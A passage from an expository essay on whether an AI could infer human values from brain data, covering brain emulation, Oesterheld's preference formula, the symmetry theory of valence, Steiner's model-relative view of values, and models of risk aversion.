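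Neuroscientists who accept the value signal continue to build on it. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) models a network around the three kinds of cell and accepts that the stimulation experiments established a causal link with choice. It also notes that researchers are still working out how functions are divided between the orbitofrontal cortex and neighbouring regions.

Much of this evidence is compatible with Hayden and Niv's hypothesis because the hypothesis is about what happens "by default". Monkeys in these experiments usually go through long training, and an animal that chooses between the same few juices thousands of times may well develop a scale for valuing them. Tomas has had no such practice at deciding whether to move closer to his daughter. An AI might find a clear signal in his brain for how much he values a drop of juice, but no number for how much he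 values the move.

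## Starting from the biophysical level

If Tomas's circuits hold no number for how much he values living near his daughter, an AI could go down another level, to ions and molecules. Although the laws of physics include no concept of wanting, they govern everything Tomas does, including telling people what he wants. Three quite different proposals start from this fact. The first is to copy the brain and let the copy work out what it values. The second is a formula for the preferences of any physical object. The third is that the goodness of an experience is a structural property of a brain state, so a good enough instrument could measure it.

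### Letting the copy decide

Nick Bostrom's term "indirect normativity" means telling an AI how to work out its goal instead of stating the goal. Christiano (2012) gave a precise version in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. Someone first records a person's brain with imaging equipment. A mathematical definition then picks out a model of the person by exhaustively searching for one that explains the recordings. The definition places this model in an imaginary environment with unlimited computing power, where the copied person thinks for as long as necessary and then outputs a number. The AI's goal is to maximize that number. Since the copied person can work out what the AI would do, they can give a high number if it would act well and a low one if it wouldn't.

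A copy of Alice would know as well as the real Alice does whether she was after the money or Bob, and could take that into account, so nobody else has to identify her motive or label anything in the brain.

The AI doesn't have to run the copy, either. It only has to reason about what the copy would probably conclude, and we can already guess that most people would give torture a low score. A commenter in *Formalizing value extrapolation*, an online discussion of the proposal, doubted that the definition would support such reasoning. Suppose the designer replaces the brain recordings with a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that matches only those recordings and nobody can reverse except by trying every possibility. The definition still picks out the same person and the same number, but an AI that can't break the code learns nothing about torture from the definition and would need ordinary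 knowledge about people to make the guess we made.

Another commenter worried that someone shut in a box for life with a moral question would become resentful or ill. Christiano replied that the copied person could create pleasant surroundings and a community to work with. But he conceded the situation might change their values. For example, people who discovered they existed only in a hypothetical might start to care more about hypothetical people. They might also make themselves an attractive companion and never work on the question.

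Because a copy keeps the person's biases, June Ku asks whether the copies would grow wiser, stagnate in their moral blind spots, go subtly insane, or slowly turn into people with different values. Safeguards might help, but Ku regards them as patches on bad input. A defender could reply that people sometimes overcome their biases by thinking and talking, and that the copies would have unlimited time for both. But someone has to decide which changes count as overcoming a bias. A designer who makes that decision is still attributing values to the person. Leaving it to the copied person lets their biases shape the deliberation, since someone too proud to take advice will design a process that excludes it.

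The proposal also depends on an implicit choice of level. It starts with brain recordings but ultimately relies on what a person concludes on reflection. Someone who thought Tomas's values were the signals in his orbitofrontal cortex would have no reason to accept his copy's conclusion over those signals. Christiano did not consider the proposal an adequate solution to controlling AI. He claimed only that it was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences.

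### How fine a copy must be

A model can explain someone's brain recordings without working as the brain does. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al.) calls a model a simulation if it only matches a system's outputs, and an emulation if it also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs at a chosen level of biophysical detail. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one, while an emulation would retrieve the memory or report having none. Christiano's plan needs an emulation, because a long deliberation in a strange environment will go far beyond anything in the recordings.

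The phrase "at a chosen level" brings back the problem of choosing a level. In a 2008 Future of Humanity Institute roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom listed eleven levels at which someone might emulate a brain.

| Emulation level | What the model represents | Nearest level of description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High-level information and its processing | Cognitive |
| 2 | Brain regions and their connections | Circuit |
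| 3 | Average activity of populations of neurons | Circuit |
| 4 | Firing of neurons and changing states of synapses | Circuit |
| 5 | Also ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages | Biophysical |
| 6 | Also concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | Biophysical |
| 7 | Also proteins and gene expression | Biophysical |
| 8–9 | Also the states of protein complexes and their places in the cell | Biophysical |
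| 10 | Also the positions of single molecules | Biophysical |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | Biophysical |

An emulation can stop at one of these levels if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that the larger and slower processes don't depend on the details of the smaller and faster ones. A computer has scale separation, so someone can emulate its bits and ignore its electric currents. In turbulent water, by contrast, predicting the large eddies requires simulating the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation isn't feasible if the brain is like turbulent water in this respect.

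In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, experts roughly agreed on levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more optimistic about high-level models, and two thought a first emulation might need level 8 or 9. In MIRI's *Randal A Koene on whole brain emulation* (2014), Koene, who had attended, complained that the roadmap dealt almost entirely with scanning the brain's structure. It didn't address system identification, the problem of working out what an unknown system does with its inputs, which he considered fundamental to deciding how much detail an emulation needs.

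A copy of a brain that is accurate enough for other purposes might not be accurate enough for reading values. Sandberg and Bostrom count an individual emulation as a success if its activity resembles that of the original brain more than that of any other brain. A copy of Tomas could pass this test and still care slightly less about his daughter than he does, and the difference might grow as the copy deliberated. Engineers could ask Tomas and his copy the same questions and compare their answers, but they couldn't check the copy's final conclusion this way, because the real Tomas can't spend a thousand years thinking about it.

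### Virtual flies

Emulating a human brain is still a long way off. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once precisely enough to detect single spikes. Anatomists have densely reconstructed about a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. In a similar volume of human cortex, they have fully checked only 104 of roughly 16,000 cells.

Research on fruit flies is much further along. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), a Russian account of the fly models, describes a 2024 map of an adult female's brain with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a model in which each neuron adds up its inputs, fires when they reach a threshold, and resets. All the neurons have the same threshold and timing, because nobody can measure these for every cell,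 and the strength of a connection depends on the number of synapses in it. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. Some of the model's other predictions held up in live flies, and some didn't.

In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems announced that it had connected this kind of model to a virtual body that walked, groomed and fed. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the company had released code for the brain model but not for the connection to the body, which was the new part. A map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, with about 166,700 neurons, appeared in *Cell* on 3 September. According to 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！* (2026), a Chinese news report, a graduate student had a virtual fly based on the map flying in the video game Minecraft two days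 later, with help from GPT-6 Astra.

*Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) examines a wave of such demonstrations and concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly. Most of the demonstrations whose source Mineault could find did not run a complete loop from sensation to movement. The fly in the title had been overtrained on one track of a rhythm game and made little use of what it saw. Other projects trained a flexible controller on top of the map, which made the map almost irrelevant.

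The missing details matter for values as well as for realism. Hunger is the nearest thing a fly has to a want, and it makes the fly extend its proboscis more readily, partly because chemical signals change how its neurons respond. Zanichelli and colleagues say that most models still largely omit such neuromodulation. A model with fixed settings can therefore get the feeding movement right while leaving out the hunger.

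Forecasts for larger brains vary. Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Asimov Press' essay *Building Brains on a Computer* estimates that just mapping a mouse brain would take about five years and $100 million, and expects a human emulation in the next few decades. The essayist, who spent a year researching a report on emulation, at first hoped that emulation would help to align AI, but has become less certain because AI is developing so fast.

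### A microprocessor with nothing hidden

Suppose the engineering succeeded and an AI had a perfect model of a person's brain. It could run the model without understanding it, as Sandberg and Bostrom emphasize, but that would not mean it could read values from the model directly. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how much investigators can learn from complete data. They studied the MOS 6502, a 3,510-transistor chip used in early home computers. Enthusiasts had already mapped its wiring and built a simulation that shows the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. The simulation can play Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and Jonas and Kording treated these games as three behaviours of an animal.

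Jonas and Kording applied standard methods from neuroscience. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into apparent types, including one that stores the chip's state and one that controls several of its registers, the small stores that hold numbers during a calculation. These groups reflect real features of the circuit, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor. They also removed transistors one at a time. Removing any of 1,565 made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining few hundred mattered for some games but not for others. An investigator might conclude that a transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong is specific to that game, when it only helps with some simple operation such as addition. Some transistors seemed tuned to the brightness of a pixel on the screen, though they had no direct role in setting it.

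Students of electrical engineering learn that such a chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, sends numbers from the registers to an arithmetic unit, and stores the result, but the methods did not reveal this. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, an earlier parable, makes a similar point with a neuropsychologist who studies computers that have been hit with hammers. She correctly finds that those with display problems have damaged video cards, but she still doesn't know how a video card works.

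These results should worry anyone who hopes to find values just by collecting more data, but they are less damaging to the juice experiments. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that they would have learned more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Neuroscientists who offer a monkey two juices are trying to do something similar when they vary the offers to test a hypothesis about what the animal is computing. The chip study supports Marr's view that investigators need some idea of the problem before they can make sense of the hardware.

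The study also shows the limits of a wiring map. The same chip runs all three games with a different program on each cartridge, so no map of the chip could reveal whether the player is supposed to climb ladders or shoot aliens. A complete physical description would include the program. It could be used to predict the screen perfectly without mentioning ladders, just as Charlie Steiner's ideal physical predictor could foresee everything a person does without mentioning wants. The description would determine the facts about the game, but an AI would still need a rule for finding the aim in them.

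### Oesterheld's formula

*Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2015) supplies such a rule. Preference utilitarianism holds that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. The blogger niplav (2023) complains that most versions don't make clear which physical structures have preferences, or where in the world those preferences are. Oesterheld considers every physical structure.

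His world is made of cells, as in the Game of Life, though they need not form a regular grid. Each cell has one of a finite number of states, and at each time step a fixed law determines the whole world's next state from its current one. A structure is any finite set of cells together with their current states, so a brain would be a structure, as would half a brain or a brain and a nearby teacup. A history *h* is the full sequence of the world's states, and a utility function *u* assigns each history a number.

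To find out what a structure *s* wants, Oesterheld imagines that someone chose it in order to maximize some utility function, and asks which one. Bayes' theorem gives

*P*(*u* | *s*) = *P*(*s* | *u*) · *P*(*u*) / *P*(*s*).

Here *P*(*s* | *u*) is the probability that an approximately rational chooser who wanted to maximize *u* would pick *s* at that time step. *P*(*u*) is the prior plausibility of *u* as a goal, and *P*(*s*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. *P*(*s* | *u*) is high when the structure *s* serves *u* unusually well, and low when almost any structure would serve *u* equally well. So a stone isn't counted as wanting disorder to increase, because that would happen with or without the stone.

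The structure's welfare is the average of all the utility functions, weighted by these probabilities:

*W*(*s*) = Σ *P*(*u* | *s*) · *u*(*h*), summed over all utility functions *u*.

The value of a whole history is the sum of *W*(*s*) over every structure at every time step. Oesterheld expects meaningless structures not to matter because their most probable utility function will be a constant, which rates all histories alike.

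The formula refers only to cells, but higher levels of description enter through the prior, *P*(*u*). Oesterheld suggests a version of Occam's razor in which each extra binary symbol needed to write a utility function in some programming language halves its prior probability. Consider the blue-minimizing robot and two possible goals, less blue in the world and fewer blue readings in its camera. Suppose someone with the first goal would be twice as likely to build this robot, since someone with the second could have covered the camera. In a language with short names for objects and their colours, the first goal might be three symbols shorter, which makes it 8 times as probable beforehand and 16 times as probable overall. In a language with short names for voltages, the second goal might instead be three symbols shorter, which makes it 4 times as probable overall.

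If we ignore all other goals, the first language gives the robot a 94 per cent chance of wanting less blue in the world, and the second gives it 20 per cent. If the robot is wearing the lens that inverts colours, clearing away blue objects would satisfy only that goal, and covering the camera would satisfy only the other. If each goal is worth 10 when satisfied and 0 otherwise, the first language favours clearing away the blue objects by 9.4 to 0.6, and the second favours covering the camera by 8 to 2. In science, enough new evidence would eventually outweigh such a small difference in starting assumptions, but here the structure is the only evidence.

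The other term, *P*(*s* | *u*), assumes a rational chooser, and Oesterheld describes his method as reversing Dennett's intentional stance with Bayes' theorem. He also equates a system's having a goal with its being the system that someone with that goal would choose. This gives strange results for artefacts. A mousetrap is an excellent choice for someone who wants dead mice, so by this definition it wants them dead. A human brain may look like a good choice for someone who wants as many descendants as possible, whether or not the person with that brain wants children.

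The final sum doesn't select one level of organization, either. Tomas counts as a structure, but so do his visual cortex, each of his neurons, and Tomas without his left thumb. If ten nearby cells make no difference to him, there are 2¹⁰ (1,024) structures made up of Tomas and some subset of those cells, and each may count separately. Oesterheld warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total, and that this is hard to check because the formula is incomputable. He also leaves several choices open, including the scale of each utility function. Doubling *u* doesn't change a structure's preferences, but it doubles their weight in the sum. He offers the formula as a first step, and it makes the necessary choices unusually easy to see.

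### Value as symmetry

The third proposal would rely on neither the copied person's judgement nor the imaginary chooser. In *Principia Qualia* (2016), Michael Johnson, a co-founder of the Qualia Research Institute, proposed the symmetry theory of valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is. Johnson assumes that for every experience there is a mathematical object with exactly the same structure, and he conjectures that the more symmetrical this object is, the more pleasant the experience. If he is right, one could in principle measure how well someone's life is going without interpreting their choices. This would be especially useful for infants and animals, who can't tell us.

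Much of the evidence for the theory is indirect. Many listeners prefer notes whose frequencies form simple ratios, such as 3 to 2, and some meditators describe their most blissful states as uniform and free of internal conflict. The institute has suggested a more direct test, which would break brain activity down into wave patterns and check whether people feel better when these patterns are in harmony.

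The musical evidence is weaker than it looks. Josh McDermott and colleagues reported in 2016 that the Tsimane', a people of the Bolivian Amazon, found consonant and dissonant chords equally pleasant. A defender could say that the symmetry has to be in the listener's brain, not in the sound, but then Western listeners' chord preferences don't support the theory until someone has examined their brains. Generalized epileptic seizures are another difficulty, because huge numbers of neurons fire together during them, yet people seldom report bliss afterwards. A defender can say that people are usually unconscious during these seizures and so have no experience that could be symmetrical.

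That reply depends on knowing which brain activity corresponds to an experience and which mathematical object represents it, and there is no accepted method for finding either. The level of description matters here too. Suppose every second cell fires in one group of neurons, and a random half of the cells fire in another. The first pattern is highly symmetrical cell by cell and the second isn't, but both look uniform when averaged over large enough patches. Complete physical data would include both descriptions, so Johnson would need a further rule for deciding which of them determines how the person feels.

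Many people would refuse wireheading, which suggests that even a perfect measure of pleasantness would leave out much of what people value. If Tomas wants to move closer to his daughter because she needs help with her children, an AI that measured only the symmetry of his brain states might advise him to stay where he is and meditate.

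## The view that no level is privileged

Every method so far has needed something from outside the brain. Ku's search needed a score for ranking algorithms, the actor-critic model needed someone to say which of its quantities is the value, and Oesterheld's formula needed a language in which to measure the length of a goal. In *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of five posts, the alignment researcher Charlie Steiner argues that no score, quantity or language is the single right one. On his view, people have values only relative to some way of modelling them, and a complete physical account of a brain leaves several of these ways acceptable.

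### What the model contributes

The series is about Goodhart's law, which says that when people optimize a measure of what they want, the measure tends to become a worse guide to it. Some dolphin trainers gave their dolphins a fish for each piece of litter removed from the pool. The dolphins learned to hoard the litter and tear it up, so that one piece earned several fish. Anyone who hears this story can see that the trainers wanted a clean pool and the dolphins wanted fish. We can tell this without knowing anything about their neurons, because we build a small model of the situation, with variables for the litter, the deliveries and the fish, in which the trainers' conduct makes sense as an attempt to get the pool clean.

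The same data can therefore yield different inferred values under different models, although the data determine the values once the model is fixed. Steiner says that he likes dancing and that he likes the taste of sugar. The first remark relies on a model that divides his day into activities, such as dancing, playing computer games and taking the bus. The second relies on a model whose states are brief sensations, such as the feel of sandpaper. Both remarks are true, but an AI that used only the second model might keep him at home eating sugar and never let him go dancing, which he thinks would obviously be wrong.

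A critic could object that this only makes values hard to infer. Biology looked hopelessly messy until biologists found the right concepts, and perhaps nobody has yet found the right ones for values. Steiner can't rule that out, but he replies that knowing the exact state of his brain would still leave room for different inferences about what he wants, so it is a mistake to treat the models as rival guesses at one hidden truth. He challenges anyone with a favourite method of detecting values to say how it models people, explain why that way is good, and compare it with reasonable alternatives. Someone who favoured the orbitofrontal cells, for example, would have to explain why a scale fitted to juice choices should be used to decide whether Tomas moves house.

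### Competent preferences

Steiner still thinks that some attributions are better than others. He calls a preference "competent" if modelling the person as an agent who has it is very useful for predicting them across a wide range of contexts. One way to measure this, he suggests, is

competence = bits of prediction gained − bits of model complexity,

taken over some period of time.

His example is a preference for two bananas over one. He gives no figures, so these are invented. A canteen offers Hana one banana or two on each of 100 days, and she takes two on 95 of them. Someone with no model of Hana must treat each choice as a coin toss, and needs 100 bits to record the choices. With the model "she prefers two, and slips 5 per cent of the time", the record takes about 29 bits, a gain of 71. If the model takes 20 bits to state, its competence is 51 bits. Oscar also says he prefers two, but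 he takes two on only 60 days, and his choice depends on how the staff word the offer and which article about bananas he read last.

| Model (invented figures) | Bits gained | Bits to state it | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hana prefers two, with 5 per cent slips | 71 | 20 | 51 |
| Hana prefers two unless her bag is heavy, with 1 per cent slips | 92 | 35 | 57 |
| Hana prefers one, with 5 per cent slips | −311 | 20 | −331 |
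| Oscar prefers two, with 40 per cent slips | 3 | 20 | −17 |

Oscar's preference is incompetent regardless of what he says about it. The length of the record also matters. If Hana's record covered only 20 days and she took two bananas on 19 of them, the first model would gain only 14 bits, which is fewer than it takes to state the model.

A preference can be competent even if the person never gets to satisfy it. If the canteen only ever gave Hana one banana, the hypothesis that she wants two could still explain her complaints. Competence is also different from importance, since people can be consistent about trivial things and vague about what matters most to them. But Steiner doubts that a preference could matter very much if it were useless for predicting what the person does. Competent preferences can also conflict, as when someone wants both to eat bacon and to stay slim.

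The measure also needs constraints, because the best predictor of a person may not contain any preferences. Steiner therefore restricts the search to "agent-shaped" models, though he admits that he can't yet define them. The model also has to allow for human limits. Some physically possible series of movements would cure cancer, but he never makes them, and a model that counted them among his options might represent him as favouring cancer. On a perverse reading of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, Hana prefers one banana but reliably picks whichever option she likes less. This reading gains the same 71 bits as the first model and takes only a little longer to state.

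Steiner compares values of this sort to the ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. The law works well for the air in a bicycle tyre and badly for a gas that is about to condense. Nobody considers it fundamental, but its failures elsewhere don't make it wrong about tyres. Similarly, "Hana prefers two bananas" is a good guide to what she will choose in a canteen, but not to whether she would want hundreds. However, nobody can derive Hana's preference from her neurons in the way physicists derive the gas law from the motion of molecules, so it is harder to tell where the description of her preference will fail.

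### Better for whom?

In the comments under June Ku's 2021 talk, Steiner suggested thinking of preferences as "in our model of the human" instead of in the human, so that an AI would work out what people want while working out how to model them. Ku replied that an AI might well rely on ordinary data about people in practice, but would still need an accurate concept of what it was approximating. Ku also suspected that Steiner believed only microphysical states exist, and maintained that physical states in the right role really are beliefs and desires.

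Steiner asked what the right role was. A simple thermostat has a metal spring that opens or closes a switch as the temperature changes. We can't tell whether it warms or cools the room until we know whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. By the same reasoning, two people who observed much the same brains in different settings might disagree about what humans value. Someone who had met only a wireheaded human might conclude that people value pleasant brain states, while someone who had met people in their ancestral environment might conclude that they value nutritious food or healthy babies.

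Ku answered that the simplest intentional systems refer only to their own sensory states. A more complex mind refers to outside things by reasoning about what causes its sensations. We are right to attribute such thoughts to it when they explain its brain's dynamics and behaviour better than thoughts about sensations alone would. What a thought refers to still depends on the world, but meaning involves more than reference, since "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may refer to the same animals without having the same meaning.

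Steiner agreed with much of this but questioned the word "better". He imagined Laplace's demon, a being with perfect knowledge of a person's brain and of physics. Without keeping track of wants, it could predict which button the person would press more reliably than any psychologist could, and it could also predict the microphysical state of the brain. "Better explanation for whom?" he asked. He would want to tell the demon, "model me according to my own standards for intentionality".

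The demon is a problem for anyone who expects explanatory value alone to choose the description. Steiner's measure counts complexity against a model because ordinary predictors have limited memory and time. The demon has no such limits, so it has no reason to prefer a model containing Hana's taste for bananas to one containing her ions. This doesn't show that wants are unreal. Dennett's chess player in the Game of Life is a real pattern even for an observer who can calculate every cell, and Steiner's view allows true statements about what people want.

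Ku could define "better" by the criteria used in the search for a decision algorithm, which don't mention an observer. But one can then ask why an AI should use those criteria and how it should weight them. Ku's realism doesn't guarantee a single answer either, because states at several levels of detail might each play the role of a desire well enough to count as one.

### Asking the person

If prediction can't determine which model to use, Steiner thinks the person being modeled should decide. He uses "meta-preferences" broadly, to include preferences about how other people model us. Someone might have views about which of their actions are mistakes, how to settle conflicts between their preferences, and how much detail a model of them should contain. Steiner doesn't want an AI to model him in the finest detail available, because it might conclude that he wanted to do whatever he did, or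 that he wanted to follow the laws of physics.

*The artificial intentional stance* gives a further reason to consult people. An AI trained to predict them efficiently might not arrive at anything like our way of describing them, because there is more than one efficient way to do it. Even the psychological models that humans use have changed over history. The choice also affects how the rest of the world is described. To think of someone as wanting to eat a strawberry, we think of the strawberry as something a person can pick and eat. An AI that attached desires to a person but described everything else as particles would have trouble connecting those desires to anything.

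Meta-preferences are no easier to find than other preferences. Steiner, in *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, considers a smoker who wants to quit. Wanting to quit could mean that the smoker would take a pill that stopped them smoking, that they feel and talk about quitting in certain ways, or that they would edit an AI's code so that it didn't count smoking among their real preferences. Steiner thinks these responses share a pattern but no essence. A smoker might talk every day about quitting but refuse the pill, and then whether they want to quit depends, again, on the observer's model.

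### The regress

This seems to lead to an infinite regress, as Steiner (2020) recognizes in *Gricean communication and meta-preferences*. If values belong to a model of humans, we have to ask which model. If the answer is the one that humans think best, we need a model of humans to find out which one they think best, and then a reason for using that model.

Let *F*(*M*) be the model that a person would want an AI to use, according to model *M*. The regress could end at a fixed point, where *F*(*M*) = *M*, because the person, as *M* describes them, would want the AI to use *M*. Suppose an AI has only two models of each person, one based on their words and one based on their deeds. It finds *F* for the first by asking the person which model they want, and *F* for the second by drafting a weekly plan from each model and seeing which plan the person follows. Here are three invented people.

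| Person | Says the AI should go by | Follows the plan based on | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivo | Deeds | Deeds | Deeds |
| Petra | Words | Deeds | Words, deeds |
| Lena | Deeds | Words | None |

The process may have one fixed point, several or none. With Ivo, the AI ends up relying on his deeds whichever model it starts with. With Petra, it keeps its initial model, and with Lena, it switches back and forth forever.

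Steiner suggests a fixed point as one way out, and hopes for one that stays close to real humans. That condition matters because a model can approve of itself after losing most of what made the person distinctive. In his talk on the smoker, he compares self-improvement to water flowing downhill. The water might collect in a nearby lake, which stands for someone recognizably human with slightly more consistent preferences, or it might run on to the ocean, where many different people would end up the same. He also warns that a person can change in sudden jumps, which makes it hard to say what counts as nearby.

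In 2020 he also suggested stopping the regress early, as people do in conversation. A driver flashes their headlights to tell another driver to check theirs. The signal works because each driver has a model of the other's reasoning, and about four layers of modelling are enough. Perhaps a few layers of meta-preferences would be enough too. If each layer changed the AI's reading half as much as the one before, all the layers after the fourth would together change it no more than the fourth did. Nobody has shown that the changes shrink like this, and Steiner fears that they don't. Unlike the driver's model, a complete model of oneself is too big for a person to hold in mind, and each higher layer of preference seems to need a bigger mind than the last.

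By the time of *Reducing Goodhart*, Steiner accepts that the process is circular and has to start somewhere. Even the decision to learn what humans want, rather than what evolution "wants", is a choice of starting point. An AI could begin with a default model and revise it as it learned how people want to be modelled. He concedes that the result depends on the default. This dependence would not harm Ivo, but for Petra the default would determine the whole result, and the designers would have chosen it for her.

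Steiner also proposes keeping many models at once and trusting them where they broadly agree. Suppose ten models of someone's tastes rate a meal out of 10. Nine give it 2, and the last gives it 1,000. The average is 101.8, so an AI that went by averages would choose this meal over any that all ten models rated 10. Averaging might be reasonable if exactly one model were true and nobody knew which. Steiner rejects that assumption, so he would give more weight to the pessimistic ratings and have the AI avoid situations where the models diverge.

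This is his most useful reply, because it works even for Lena. The AI could act where her words and deeds agree and be cautious about everything else. But someone still has to decide which models to include. Steiner lists comparing preferences between models with different vocabularies as an unsolved problem, and he leaves the rule for combining them to meta-preferences too. Caution can also fail, because new technology will sometimes put people in situations where the models disagree about every option, including doing nothing.

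### Quine's rabbit

The philosopher W. V. Quine had reached a similar view about meaning in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The linguist will naturally translate this as "rabbit", but "undetached part of a rabbit" and "brief stage in the life of a rabbit" fit the same occasions, since whenever one is present, so are the others. Pointing to a rabbit twice and asking whether it is the same gavagai won't help, because the linguist must also translate "same" and can adjust that translation to fit. Quine concluded that conflicting translation manuals could each fit everything the speakers were disposed to say, and that there would be no fact about which was right.

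Similarly, Laplace's demon has all the physical facts about a person, but those facts don't determine which model of the person it should use to work out what they want. Lewis denied that beliefs and desires could be indeterminate in this way, at least when two interpretations both met every constraint perfectly.

The models of Steiner are not as evenly matched as Quine's translation manuals, which fit the evidence equally well. A model of Hana's circuits might predict how long she hesitates over the bananas, while a model of her as a person might not. But the choice between models matters more than the choice between manuals. A linguist who translates "gavagai" as "undetached part of a rabbit" can still hunt just as well with the speakers, but an AI that chooses the wrong model of Steiner may keep him at home with a bowl of sugar.

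Under either kind of indeterminacy, many interpretations are still wrong. The linguist can't translate "gavagai" as "it is raining" if people say it on dry days. The two models on which Hana usually prefers two bananas are only 6 bits apart, so a different period or a different way of counting complexity could reverse their order. Neither change would make the model on which she prefers one banana and slips 5 per cent of the time acceptable, because it would be 311 bits worse than tossing a coin even if it took no bits to state. The perverse reading, on which she reliably takes what she likes less, predicts her choices. But Hana would presumably reject it if asked, and an AI guided by her meta-preferences would then have grounds to drop it.

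Sometimes the remaining readings agree. On any reasonable model, the dolphin trainers wanted the litter out of the pool, so an AI could clean the pool without deciding which model was best. Steiner calls a preference like this "one-sided", but he doesn't expect every question to have such an answer. If an AI had to decide whether people should let a machine destroy their brains to copy them, he thinks similar people might disagree, and one person's answer might depend on the order in which they had read certain books.

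## Do the values change with the level? Risk, delay and addiction

The AI that keeps Steiner at home with his sugar is imaginary, so it doesn't show how often changing the level would change what an AI concludes a real person wants. Researchers have studied three kinds of behaviour closely enough, and at enough levels, to allow a better test. People turn down small bets that favour them, they choose less money today over more money later, and some keep using drugs they say they want to give up.

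Two descriptions of a person can differ in the quantities they contain, and then an experiment could favour one of them. They can also contain the same quantities but differ over which is a want and which is an error. In either case, an AI might act differently depending on which description it uses, but learning more about the brain will help to choose between them only if the quantities differ.

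### Small bets and large ones

Greta, a hypothetical person, turns down a bet on a fair coin that would lose her $100 on tails and win her $110 on heads. The standard explanation in economics is that each extra dollar matters less to her the more she has, so winning $110 would help her less than losing $100 would hurt her. If so, an observer could read her utility of wealth from the bets she takes and refuses.

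In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin showed what this explanation implies for someone who would refuse the bet however rich or poor she was. Let *u*(*w*) be Greta's utility at wealth *w*, and *u*′(*w*) the value to her of one more dollar. Her refusal means that

*u*(*w* + 110) − *u*(*w*) ≤ *u*(*w*) − *u*(*w* − 100).

Each of the 110 dollars she might win is worth at least as much as the last of them, and each of the 100 she might lose is worth at most as much as the last of those. It follows that

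110 · *u*′(*w* + 110) ≤ 100 · *u*′(*w* − 100).

So each time Greta becomes $210 richer, the value of a dollar to her falls by at least an eleventh, and these falls compound. If a dollar is worth 1 unit to her now, the next $210 are worth at most 210 units, the $210 after that at most 191, and any gain, however large, at most 2,310. Losing $1,680 would take away at least 2,401 units, so she must refuse a coin toss between losing $1,680 and winning a billion dollars. Rabin's tighter version of the argument gets the same result with a loss of only $1,000.

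Hardly anyone would refuse that. An AI that read Greta's utility of wealth from her choices about small bets would keep her pension in cash, insure her kettle and advise her against buying a house.

One can keep reading values from choices by changing what utility is defined over. In *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, Schechter (2006) reports a reply by Cox and Sadiraj that Rabin's result is a problem for the utility of wealth but not for the utility of income. Rabin and Richard Thaler favoured loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. It is part of prospect theory, the account of risky choice that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. An AI that took loss aversion to be one of Greta's values would still insure the kettle, because she would hate paying for a new one, but it could let her buy the house.

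### A noisy sense of number

Greta may instead want as much money as she can get but misjudge the amounts. In *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021) start from how people guess the number of dots in a cloud at a glance. People's errors grow in proportion to the number, and they underestimate large clouds. Evidence suggests that the brain also keeps an approximate sense of the size of written numerals, alongside the exact symbols. Khaw and colleagues suggest that people use this approximate sense when they evaluate a bet.

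In their model, a sum of money *X* produces an internal signal *r*, drawn from a normal distribution with mean log *X* and standard deviation *ν*. The person also has expectations about what sums are likely, and *σ* is the spread of those expectations on the same logarithmic scale. Given the signal, the best estimate of the sum is

estimate = exp(*α* + *βr*), where *β* = *σ*² / (*σ*² + *ν*²)

and *α* is a constant. Because *β* is less than 1, the estimate shrinks large sums by a greater proportion than small ones. The prize in a gamble has to be larger than the sure sum it competes with, so it loses more in the estimate. Someone offered either a sure sum *C* or a chance *p* of winning *X* will then gamble with probability

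Φ( [log(*X*/*C*) − (1/*β*) log(1/*p*)] / (√2 *ν*) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. She is equally likely to take either option when *X*/*C* = (1/*p*)^(1/*β*), which is more than the fair ratio of 1/*p*.

Khaw and colleagues fitted this model to a subject from a 1951 experiment who could pay 5 cents for an even chance of winning *X*. With *σ* at 0.26 and *ν* at 0.07, *β* is about 0.93. The subject should take a fair bet, which has a 10-cent prize, about 31 per cent of the time, and a bet with a 12-cent prize about 91 per cent of the time. Khaw and colleagues report a point of indifference of about 10.7 cents, or 7 per cent better than fair, while the rounded figures here give 10.5 cents.

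The formula depends only on the ratio of *X* to *C*, not on how much money the subject already has. Rabin's compounding therefore doesn't occur, and a person can demand an extra 7 per cent on a bet of 5 cents without demanding absurd terms on a bet of thousands of dollars.

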